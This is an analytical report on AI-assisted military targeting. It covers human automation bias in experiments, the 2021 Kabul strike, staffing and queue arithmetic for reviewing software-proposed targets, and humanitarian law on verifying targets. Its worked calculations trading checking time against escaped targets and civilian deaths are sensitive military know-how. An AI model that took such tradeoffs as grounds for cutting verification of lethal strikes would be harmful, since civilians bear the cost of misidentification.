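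The published averages are too coarse to show how often people gave up a correct answer. If the students were as accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed as in the rest, they must have abandoned about 53% of their correct answers in those trials. But the same calculation for the online study implies that people abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. The averages also mix mistakes about enemies with mistakes about civilians, so neither study yields a detection rate or a wrongful rejection rate.

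An older experiment used a question with no right answer. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, Klichowski (2020) asked 1,500 people online to imagine a police officer in a room with six people, one of whom was a terrorist who would kill everyone within a minute. The only clues were how many Facebook friends each person had and how often each one posted. Two of the six were average on both counts, and almost nobody who worked without advice picked either of them. When an AI named one of those two, 35% of the participants chose that person. In a second experiment, 55 students watched a robot make the same baseless choice, and over 85% agreed with it.

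Some of the students still defended the robot's choice after the researchers told them it made no sense, because they assumed the robot knew something they did not. Analysts may be more likely to assume this, since real targeting software does process data they have not seen. Nobody in the scenario could be identified as the terrorist, so the experiment cannot measure either error rate.

### When the machine is often wrong

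How much people trust a machine depends partly on the mistakes they see it make. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), earlier studies often found that false alarms damaged trust and performance more than misses did. That could matter for targeting, because a review queue consists entirely of the software's alarms. An analyst who keeps finding civilians in the queue may start to reject more proposals, including correct ones.

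That pattern may not hold everywhere. Most of those studies used difficult tasks, in which people could easily overlook a miss. When another experiment used errors that were easy to notice, misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally. Military analysts will rarely notice the software's misses, which never reach their screens. They also may not find out about many of its false alarms, because it can be hard to establish who the dead were after a strike. Analysts could therefore keep trusting bad software for a long time.

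The two kinds of error can also make each other worse. In a fault-detection task, when the AI missed a real fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time, people's performance fell by more than the sum of the drops from each error alone. Perhaps the highlighted area drew their attention away from the fault. An analyst could similarly study the building that the software has marked and overlook the one next to it. This suggests that reviewers' error rates depend on the software's, though it doesn't show what those rates are.

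### Eight hours over Kabul

More time to look does not guarantee a better judgement. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike near Kabul airport killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people had watched the target for hours with a firm idea of what they were looking at. The accounts of the strike attribute the mistake to these people, not to software, so it is not a case of automation bias.

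Days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. Intelligence linked a white Toyota Corolla to certain locations. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later judged that first link "reasonable". The team had no intelligence from the ground and was tracking several vehicles at once.

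It followed the Corolla for about eight hours. Analysts saw the driver load heavy objects that looked like jugs and feared they were bomb-making materials, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The objects later appeared to be harmless. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the video also showed a child at the compound shortly before the strike, although Said thought analysts could easily have missed the child.

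Said interviewed 29 people and found no violation of the law. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek information that fits an existing belief and to read ambiguous information as support for it. According to The Intercept (2021), these errors arose during the eight hours of surveillance meant to establish what the car was doing.

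Watching for longer can make a mistake worse. Suppose analysts start with a 10% suspicion that a driver is a bomber. They then see him do five things, such as loading containers or stopping at a building, that an aid worker does just as often as a bomber. The probability should stay at 10%, because these actions aren't evidence either way. If the analysts treat each one as twice as likely to come from a bomber, their estimate rises to 78%. More video of the same kind would raise it further without adding any evidence.

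The analysts may also have had too little time. Said concluded that the compressed timeline had made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, although the general in charge of US Central Command had denied that the strike was rushed. Both may be right, because eight hours was long enough to collect many ambiguous pictures but perhaps not long enough to find out who the driver was. Finding out where Ahmadi worked might have exposed the mistake, but another hour of similar video probably would not have.

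### Why aerial pictures mislead

*Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) also describes an Israeli attack in Gaza on 16 July 2014 that resembled the Kabul strike. Drone operators had identified several figures as Hamas operatives, but the figures were all children. Four died and four others were injured. An Israeli military investigation attributed the mistake to a misreading of the drone images.

Some of the difficulty is technical. A camera records only one area for a limited time. Infrared sensors can detect people at night but do not show colour, so an analyst may be unable to see the red cross on a medical building. The footage often has no sound. Viewers tend to fill such gaps with what they expect and may not notice that anything is missing.

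Video can also distract people from other evidence. Krebs cites a simulation by John McGuirl, Nadine Sarter and David Woods in which people made decisions under pressure using live aerial pictures, spoken messages and written data. They trusted the pictures most, and nearly all missed important changes that only the other sources revealed. In another experiment, people on a patrol exercise who had a video feed from a vehicle ahead of them took longer to get their bearings and respond to threats than people without one, and reported a heavier workload.

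Adding drone footage to a review may help less than its independence from the phone records would suggest, because knowing that the software has flagged a man can influence how an analyst interprets the video. The analyst's interpretations of the footage and the phone records may then not be independent, even if the two sources are.

Aerial pictures provide essential information about who is near a target, and Krebs does not argue that armies would decide better without them. She calls the evidence from individual strikes anecdotal. The four operations she examines all went wrong, so they help to explain how analysts misread pictures but cannot show how often this happens.

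### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

The participants in these experiments were students, cadets and members of the public, not working military analysts. They judged simple pictures, often within seconds, and their mistakes killed no one. Professional analysts have more training, other sources of evidence and colleagues who may object, but they may also be tired, frightened for their own troops or under orders to produce targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can require staff to trust software more than they should, and an experiment on individuals would not detect that.

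In the aircraft and drone tests, participants also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think first might reduce excessive trust in the machine. If it does, reviewers who see the software's proposal first may defer to it more than these participants did.

The proportion of wrong advice was artificial too. In the aircraft test about half of the advice was wrong, and in the drone studies the robot disagreed half the time. Researchers have a good reason to include many errors, since it is hard to measure how people respond to rare ones. To estimate a detection rate of around 60% to within 10 percentage points either way, a researcher needs about 92 wrong proposals. That takes about 184 proposals in total if half are wrong, 920 if one in ten is wrong, and 9,200 if one in a hundred is wrong. But if people grow less watchful as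 errors become rarer, a test with many errors would overestimate the share of errors that reviewers catch in an army whose software is usually right.

An army could in principle calculate both rates from its own records if it later found out which approved and rejected proposals had been right. Wrongful rejections would be especially hard to confirm, because the army would have to keep investigating people it had decided not to attack.

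## How much time does verification take, and what does delay cost?

An army that wants its reviewers to spend longer on each proposal must either employ more of them or check fewer proposals. The number who must be on duty at any moment is:

reviewers needed = proposals per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

If software proposes 80 targets an hour, checking them all takes two reviewers at one minute per target, 14 at ten minutes and 40 at half an hour. The other columns apply the formula to two much larger numbers, both connected with the US system Maven.

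| Time per check | 80 proposals an hour | 5,000 a day | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| 10 minutes | 14 | 35 | 167 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 105 | 500 |

Keeping 40 reviewers on duty around the clock takes 120 people in eight-hour shifts, or 240 if a second person repeats every check.

Even these numbers are too low, because proposals do not arrive evenly. A reviewer who needs ten minutes per check can handle six proposals an hour. If three an hour arrive at random, each waits an average of five minutes before the reviewer starts on it, by the standard formula for such queues. At 5.4 an hour, the average wait is 45 minutes, even though the reviewer is idle a tenth of the time. At six an hour, which the staffing formula allows, the queue keeps growing. A larger team copes better with bursts, but it also needs some spare reviewers.

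### What the published figures count

Many of the older figures on speed come from the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that developed the Maven Smart System in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes how the basic procedure worked one evening in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

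In an early test, analysts who let software show them where to look finished in about 60 minutes instead of more than 320. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the Corps's work on AI targeting, put precision at 44% for the software alone, about 85% for humans alone and over 95% for the two together. If precision means the share of flagged objects that were real targets, 56 of every 100 flags were wrong, and the analysts must have rejected about 54 of them. That would be a detection rate of about 96%, far above the 60% in the worked example. But these are the Corps's own figures, with no published sample size, and they concern finding objects in images, not judging whether a man with suspicious phone records is a fighter.

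The best-known claim about staffing is that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors involved with the system and watched one exercise. Units in the Maven exercises fired at practice targets, so overlooking a civilian could not cause a death.

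Probasco also reports the army's goal of making 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Twenty people who divided this work and did nothing else would have 72 seconds for each decision. A general at the Corps said in 2024 that soldiers could pass a target along in under a minute, according to the trade publication C4ISRNET, but that is the time it takes to send the data, not to verify it. In another report from that year, by the military electronics association AFCEA, General Cogbill of the same Corps gave Maven a grade of "C" and warned that AI could lead its users to a wrong conclusion.

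In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a US Air Force officer. That averages about 340 strikes a day. The reporter Katrina Manson, cited by GZERO Media (2026), says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Her figures describe capacity, so they don't show how many targets the system proposed on any actual day, or how many of those people approved.

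The evidence for Ukraine is mostly testimony. Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times there from hours to minutes, and that an approval button alone did not prove human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that early in the war American staff passed what they found to Ukrainian forces, who sometimes acted on it within seconds.

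None of these figures shows how many minutes a person spent verifying a target. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that judging whether fast decisions are adequately vetted would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources support it.

Judging by the staffing formula, a large army could carry out longer checks than it may be making now. Half-hour checks on 5,000 proposals a day would occupy 105 reviewers at a time, or about 315 in three shifts. That is less than a sixth of the staff of the 2003 cell, though many of those people did other jobs. Trained analysts and translators are scarce, and some checks also need a drone. But where a check consists of someone reading the evidence on a screen, its length depends partly on how many people the army chooses to employ.

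### Three ways to lose a real target

An army that reviews targets can miss a real one because the reviewer rejects it, it disappears during the check, or nobody gets round to checking it. The wrongful rejection rate measures only the first kind of miss.

Suppose software makes 80 proposals an hour, 72 of which are real targets, and 20 reviewers spend half an hour on each proposal. They can check 40 an hour, including about 36 real targets, so the other 36 go unchecked. Of the 36 real targets they check, they wrongly reject 5%, or about two. If another four have driven away by the time the check is finished, the army has missed 42 of the 72 real targets, at least for that hour.

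A commander who saw only the total number of missed targets might blame overly cautious reviewers and tell them to approve more readily. That would recover two targets at most, and reviewers would mistakenly approve more civilians as targets. Doubling the number of reviewers would clear the backlog. Ten-minute checks would also clear it and let fewer targets escape, but reviewers would probably catch fewer of the software's errors.

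The unchecked proposals also include about four that wrongly target civilians. Those civilians are safe as long as the army attacks only targets that someone has reviewed. If it starts approving proposals automatically when the queue gets long, the same staff shortage will put them in danger.

### A building and a missile launcher

There is usually time to verify a target that doesn't move. The US military traditionally takes 72 hours to plan a given day's air sorties, according to CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, and a half-hour check is less than 1% of that. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) divides targeting into six phases and places verification in the second. After that, planners still have to choose a weapon and assign forces before the attack, so they have several chances to check the target again.

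If a reviewer wrongly rejects an ammunition depot as a target today, someone can reconsider it tomorrow with a new satellite picture. The delay may matter if trucks are about to empty the depot, but the army hasn't necessarily lost the target. Planners can still run short of time when a war opens with hundreds of attacks at once, as they reportedly did before the strike on a school in Minab.

A fleeting target is one that an army can attack only briefly before it moves or disappears. Manson told Bateman that many targets in Iran would have been "dynamic", meaning that they were moving or that planners had not chosen them in advance. A mobile missile launcher is an obvious example, because its crew can drive it out of a tunnel, fire and leave.

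Suppose half of all launchers have moved on ten minutes after a drone spots them. About 93% are still there after one minute, 50% after ten minutes and 12% after half an hour. Now suppose drones report 100 launchers, of which 90 are real and 10 are civilian lorries, and reviewers make a ten-minute check of each. At the usual rates, they recognise 60% of the lorries that remain and wrongly reject 5% of the real launchers that remain. During the check 45 launchers leave, and the reviewers wrongly reject two of the rest. Five lorries also leave, and the reviewers recognise three of the other five. Compared with firing at once, the check loses 47 launchers and averts eight wrongful strikes, or about six launchers lost for each wrongful strike averted. For 100 buildings, which can't move, the same rates of error would mean 0.75 real targets lost for each wrongful strike averted.

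An army short of reviewers therefore has good reason to check the launchers first and leave the buildings until the evening, but much less reason to check the buildings as hurriedly as the launchers.

### The military case for speed

A launcher that escapes during a check may fire an hour later at an airbase or a city. Suppose each escaped launcher kills an average of two people, among the attacker's own troops or the civilians they are defending, and each wrongful strike on a lorry kills three. In the example, the ten-minute check then saves 24 people in and around the lorries but leads to 94 deaths elsewhere. Someone who cares only about saving lives, and counts every life equally, would tell the army to skip the check.

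Armies also compete with the enemy on speed. Lyngaas explains that military planners speak of a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the faster side has the advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, said that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", according to TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*. If a small country fighting off an invasion takes half an hour over decisions that the invader makes in one minute, it may lose the war, and its civilians may suffer as a result. Bateman makes a qualified version of this argument about Taiwan, where faster systems might hold off a Chinese attack for long enough to matter.

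AI has probably protected troops already. According to The Washington Institute, the commander of US Air Force special operations credited it with cutting the time it took to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. In Somalia, according to Manson's interview with Hendrix, an early Maven algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. But a target needs more checking than a warning, because a mistaken strike can kill someone, while a false warning only makes a pilot turn away unnecessarily.

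The launcher argument is strong when most of the reports are right. Suppose the urgency is the same, but only 20 of the 100 vehicles are launchers and 80 are lorries. The same check now loses about 10 launchers, which leads to about 21 deaths, but it averts 64 wrongful strikes that would have killed 192 people. The belief that there is no time to check often rests on the same evidence as the belief that the target is real. The team that tracked Zemari Ahmadi's car through Kabul, for example, believed it was preventing a bombing, and delay could have been disastrous if he had been a bomber.

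The same reasoning explains why some officers would accept less accurate software at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, nearly everything left in it is hostile, so an algorithm that can barely tell one ship from another might be good enough. Manson reports that people made this argument to her. The argument holds only if every fishing boat has heard the warning and been able to leave.

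Attacking individual targets quickly also doesn't guarantee success in the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. An aircrew within range of a launcher may still need a fast strike, but this weakens the case for rushing through a list of fixed targets, since an army that is running out of targets has time to check the remaining ones.

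### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said US forces in Afghanistan in the late 2000s and early 2010s could not find targets as quickly because data was hard to gather and analyse. Manson writes that five people might watch drone video all day and still miss a lot. Lyngaas reports that better software eased that problem, but the extra data then required more people to review potential targets and carry out the missions.

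If it takes 300 minutes to find a target and 30 to check it, the check is 9% of the total time, and shortening it would save little. If software cuts the search to five minutes, the same 30-minute check is 86% of the total. An officer ordered to speed up the process further will then look at shortening the check.

The number of proposals can grow as well. Fourteen reviewers making ten-minute checks can complete 84 an hour, just enough to keep up with 80 proposals. If new software produces 400, the backlog grows by 316 every hour. The army can put 67 reviewers on duty, leave most proposals unchecked, raise the software's threshold so that it proposes fewer targets, or cut each check to about two minutes. Shorter checks are the tempting choice because they need no new staff and drop no proposals.

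US Central Command describes the effect of AI differently. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that the software did the initial screening so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). That could be true. In the Corps's early test, the software saved more than four hours per search, which analysts could spend either checking what it had found or running four more searches.

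It is unclear which of these happened in Iran. GZERO Media relays Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding", and Feldstein told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but neither gives a figure. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found that people had taken part at six points in the decision process. She told Hendrix that with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points and leaving them to supervise at a fourth, although a commander still made the final decision to strike. Removing a person from the process saves time, but it also removes someone who might have noticed a mistake before it reached the commander.

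The queue disappears if checks are short enough. Some reviewers in Gaza reportedly took 20 seconds per proposal. At that rate, one person could check 180 proposals an hour, more than twice the 80 that 40 people could check if each proposal took half an hour.

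## What does humanitarian law require of those who verify a target?

The main rule on verification is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects the victims of war. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they have to do "everything feasible" to confirm that their target is a military objective. A military objective is a person or object that the law allows them to attack. They must check that the target is not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. No rule of war sets a minimum time for these checks or a maximum number of mistakes.

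The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they must still follow customary international law. This law comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it, and it generally binds states whatever treaties they have signed. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, counts the precautions in Article 57(2) among the rules that bind every state. Wolf calls the verification rule only "likely" customary, both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups.

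*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) reports that the US accepts most of the Protocol's targeting rules as customary law. In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required the army to have "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian's identity and activities before attacking them for taking part in hostilities.

### Who owes the duty?

At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties. Most delegations disagreed. According to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Jensen quotes, they wanted one rule that would also cover junior officers in close combat. Under the UK's military manual, the duty falls on anyone who has any discretion in how to carry out the attack, from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens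 fire on their own initiative.

By that test, the analyst who had three minutes to review Christo's risk score owes the duty, because they could have rejected the proposal. The officers who set the three-minute limit and the threshold of seven probably owe it too.

A pilot may be able to verify much less. Jensen discusses an example by the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which bad weather prevents an F-16 pilot from seeing the target. The pilot has to trust the aircraft's systems and the staff, including a lawyer, who reviewed the target beforehand. Jensen concludes that responsibility lies with everyone who planned or decided on the attack, not only with the person who releases the bomb. But each of them may assume that someone else has checked the target. The 1987 commentary also holds the high command responsible for training junior personnel to make such decisions correctly. For analysts,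 this training should include how their software goes wrong.

### What has to be verified?

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on this target, and confirm that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes. In Christo's case, an army could do the first three tasks well and still kill his cousin, who had borrowed the phone.

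The duty to verify concerns a particular person or object, so evidence about a place or a category is not enough. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. A bare claim that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls was no defence. A risk score is harder to assess, because it reflects how often people with similar records turn out to be fighters. Sari's argument doesn't rule out such evidence, but the evidence has to justify attacking the particular person.

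Lawyers also disagree about what makes someone a target. The Red Cross holds that members of an armed group are targets at all times only if they have a continuous combat function. It counts the group's other members as civilians, whom an army may attack only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss think any member is a target, apart from medical and religious personnel. Software may correctly identify the group's accountant as a member because he phones the same people as its fighters do. Proposing him as a target would be correct on Schmitt and Schauss's view, but probably a false positive on the Red Cross's. An army therefore can't measure how often its software is wrong until it has settled this question.

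An object must pass two tests to count as a military target. A bridge, for example, must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances. If enemy troops might someday cross a remote bridge but could easily go another way, the bridge may fail the second test even if it passes the first.

Verification can also go out of date. A building that houses an enemy headquarters may stop being a target when the staff move out, so the UK manual requires constant review of target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, being on an approved list is not enough to establish that something is a target. Sari points out that the attacker's headquarters approves a file about the target, and may do so weeks before the strike. Someone has to match the file to the real building just before the attack, a step that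 armies call positive identification. But the file may be wrong even when a crew correctly identifies the building it describes.

### What does "everything feasible" mean?

The Red Cross put two versions of the rule to governments in 1973. One required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, and the other required them to take "all reasonable steps" to do so. The British delegation called the first version an unrealistic, absolute obligation. Belgium thought that a duty to take precautions made sense only as a duty to use certain means, not as a duty to achieve a result. The conference settled on requiring attackers to do "everything feasible".

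A strike on a civilian therefore does not by itself prove that the attacker broke this rule, and an army that skips a feasible check breaks it even if the target turns out to be military.

The UK, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, among others, declared what they understood by "feasible" when they ratified the Protocol. The accepted meaning is "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A treaty on incendiary weapons uses the same definition. Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in humanitarian law, draws on the Red Cross commentary in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) and similarly writes that what is practicable depends on the information, time and technical means available.

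Under New Zealand's manual, the military considerations that commanders should take into account include what reconnaissance they have available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much danger their forces would face in gathering more. An army may therefore consider the resources and risk a check would involve, although lawyers disagree about how to weigh these against the civilians the check would protect.

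Armies also have to prepare for verification before any particular target appears. In 2000, a committee reporting to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about potential targets. It said the commander must also direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly during operations.

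The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp goes further and argues that states must develop the means of gathering information that their resources allow. On that argument, an army that buys software that can propose 5,000 targets a day but hires only enough reviewers for 500 cannot simply plead a shortage of reviewers. But this is one scholar's interpretation, and the committee's report sets no staffing level.

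### Does the duty cover the software?

Wolf argues that the duty to verify must cover every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake. Lawyers usually discuss one of these stages, the assessment of whether something like a bridge is a military objective. Wolf imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target. To protect its pilots, it then orders them to bomb from so high that they cannot tell this factory from similar civilian ones nearby, and they hit the wrong one. If the duty ended with the legal assessment, the army could lawfully undo that careful assessment by identifying the target carelessly.

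For an AI decision support system, the duty therefore starts long before an analyst sees a name. It covers the decision to use software, the choice of proxy features and threshold, and the method of finding the person afterwards. At each stage, the army must take the feasible steps that would make a mistaken attack less likely. Wolf infers this mainly from the purpose of Article 57, but the committee on the NATO campaign also treated identification as part of the commander's duty.

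Gbele also concludes that if an army uses a system to process intelligence, its commanders must assess the system's reliability as well as verify the target. Otherwise a person could approve a strike after seeing only what an opaque or poorly tested system had selected. Gbele says this obligation could fall under the Protocol's duty to verify or its separate duty to take feasible precautions when choosing the means and methods of an attack.

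The first ground seems strong because it applies an existing requirement to a new source of intelligence. Under the Red Cross commentary, commanders who rely on an intelligence service remain responsible for assessing the reliability of its information, and there is no obvious reason to treat a program's output more leniently. The first precaution listed in the Pentagon's law of war manual is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. Under Denmark's manual, several independent types of intelligence are preferable, which would help catch the mistranslation that four analysts in a row could not detect.

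A reviewer cannot carry out this duty alone, because someone who sees one case at a time may have no way of knowing how often the software is wrong. The army has to test the system and give the reviewer the results. It is less clear how much testing is feasible in the first week of a war, and Gbele proposes no minimum.

### How certain must an attacker be?

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one. Under Article 52(3), if they are unsure whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, is being used to help the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not.

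Neither article explains how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. It can't be any doubt at all, because soldiers are almost never completely certain. The Red Cross commentary comes closest to that position. It requires attackers to seek more information even if they have only slight doubt, which many military lawyers reject as unrealistic. States have adopted various standards, which Sari collects:

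| State | Standard |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Treat the person as a civilian only in cases of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty that the target is lawful |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation |

These standards could lead to very different results. Suppose an army attacked 100 people, each with a 51% probability of being a fighter. Every attack would meet the Norwegian standard, but about 49 of those attacked would be civilians. If the army instead required a probability of at least 95%, one possible reading of "reasonable certainty", it would expect at most five civilians among 100 people attacked.

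Some states have also limited the presumption or disputed its legal force. Britain and France declared that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's manual denied that the two articles reflected customary law, which Schmitt and Schauss considered a mistake. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law on cyber operations, treats the presumption as customary for people but reports that its experts could not agree about objects. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine recognised the presumption only for objects.

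Schmitt and Schauss think the search for a single threshold is a mistake. They argue that attackers may accept more uncertainty when a target is more valuable, and they express the idea as an inequality:

*V*(effect) × *P*(effect) > *V*(harm) × *P*(harm)

*V*(effect) is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, and *P*(effect) is the probability of achieving it. That probability depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon works, and whether killing this person would have the desired effect. The other side contains the harm done if the target is a civilian and the probability of causing that harm.

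If the weapon is sure to kill and a fighter's death is sure to have the desired effect, the inequality becomes the threshold rule *k*/(*k* + 1) from the earlier example, except that *k* now falls as the target's value rises. If the benefit of killing a senior commander is twice the harm of mistakenly killing a civilian, *k* is 0.5, and a probability above 33% that the target is correctly identified would be enough.

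That result is troubling. An army could attack a man who is probably a civilian because he would be a very valuable target if he were not, and the presumption of civilian status would then mean little. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, assign no values and accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But if good intelligence gives a 40% probability that the man is a lawful target, that isn't speculation, and their inequality doesn't rule out attacking him.

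The legal philosopher Adil Haque avoids this result by combining a sliding scale with a minimum. In his view, the evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, whatever the target's value. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to let a dangerous one go. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, borrows several levels of proof from American law on police searches. He would require the least evidence against conventional military forces and the most against unconventional targets far from active fighting. Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings moral philosophy into the law and that Corn's levels are too rigid.

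Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. But his account of verification also shows why attackers who are certain enough may still have to check further. Suppose analysts are 80% sure that a man asleep in a house is an enemy commander, and a translator who could check the key message will arrive in ten minutes. The inequality might favour attacking now. But if the man is unlikely to leave and the attackers would lose almost nothing by waiting, checking the message is feasible, so Article 57 requires it.

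A sliding scale is also difficult to build into software that applies one threshold to everyone. If an army treats every resident who scores seven as a target, it requires the same evidence against a suspected commander as against a suspected cook. To follow Schmitt and Schauss, it would have to tell the two apart and set a higher threshold for the cook.

### When is a method too inaccurate to use at all?

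An army may cite military disadvantage as a reason not to take an extra precaution, but not as a reason to attack civilians. The Protocol bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks that use methods that cannot be directed at one. An army may not use a method that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, even if it has no other method and a better one would be ruinously expensive or take years to develop.

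Wolf applies this limit to targeting software. He thinks using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack if the proxy features produce an extremely high rate of false positives and the human reviewers do not correct it. The relevant figure is therefore the share of civilians among the people reviewers approve. If 990 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, which is about as bad as the phone-record search for couriers in Pakistan could have been, a reviewer with the usual rates would approve 396 civilians and about 10 real targets. Almost 98% of the approved targets would still be civilians, which would be hard to describe as distinguishing civilians from real targets.

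Wolf does not say what rate would be low enough, and the Protocol gives no figure. A method that is wrong 98% of the time is surely unlawful, while a 1% error rate alone probably does not make a method unlawful. Between those extremes, the question is again which further precautions are feasible.

### Does the law require a human reviewer?

Everyone in this debate accepts that people remain legally responsible for attacks, but they disagree about whether a person must make the legal judgement or may leave it to a machine that judges well enough. Most of the argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it also affects how much a human reviewer has to contribute when software proposes a target.

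The Red Cross holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. In its view, a machine may perform technical tasks, but deciding whether someone is a civilian depends on context and values, which a general target profile cannot capture. It says the design and use of AI decision support systems must also enable combatants to make these judgements. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who also advocate human control, argue that someone who presses a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. At UN talks in 2019, Germany and Greece also said that the law requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets.

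Jensen replies that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a person to perform it. He sees no legal reason to insist on a person if a machine could do the analysis better. He quotes the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, who argued in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of complying with the law but is not "an end in itself". Jensen also argues that the commanders who sent a machine into battle would be accountable for its mistakes, along with the people who developed and approved it, contrary to the objection that nobody would be.

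The article's wording does not settle the matter. "Those who plan or decide" naturally refers to people, but a rule can bind people without specifying what tools they use. Sari argues that a machine can even apply the presumption of civilian status, by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. A commander still has to answer for the machine's programming, including whether that level is high enough.

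Sari also finds a contradiction in the Red Cross's position. Nobody can verify an autonomous weapon's particular target before launch, so if only a person may verify targets, every such weapon is unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the Red Cross and most states do not. The objection is much weaker for decision support systems, where a person approves each target and could therefore make the legal judgement the Red Cross asks for.

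States have not resolved the dispute. According to Sari, a June 2026 draft from the UN's expert group calls for human judgement and control without requiring constant direct control. One passage mentions "assessment of legal obligations by a human". That could mean a person must make every legal judgement, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

Even on Sari's view, the duty to do everything feasible requires an army to involve people, other things being equal, if they can feasibly verify targets with greater confidence than the machine. He would allow a machine to verify targets alone only if it can do so well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians, for instance when human review would take so long that the attack would lose almost all its value.

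On this view, the case for a reviewer depends on what the reviewer adds. A reviewer who rejects 5% of the civilians and 5% of the fighters doesn't change the share of civilians among the approved targets. Under Sari's reading, an army has no reason to keep such a reviewer, but it may be obliged to provide more time, better evidence or a better reviewer. The Red Cross would also object to a reviewer who clicks without judging the target, because it believes the law reserves that judgement for people.

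## When does an extra verification step become legally required?

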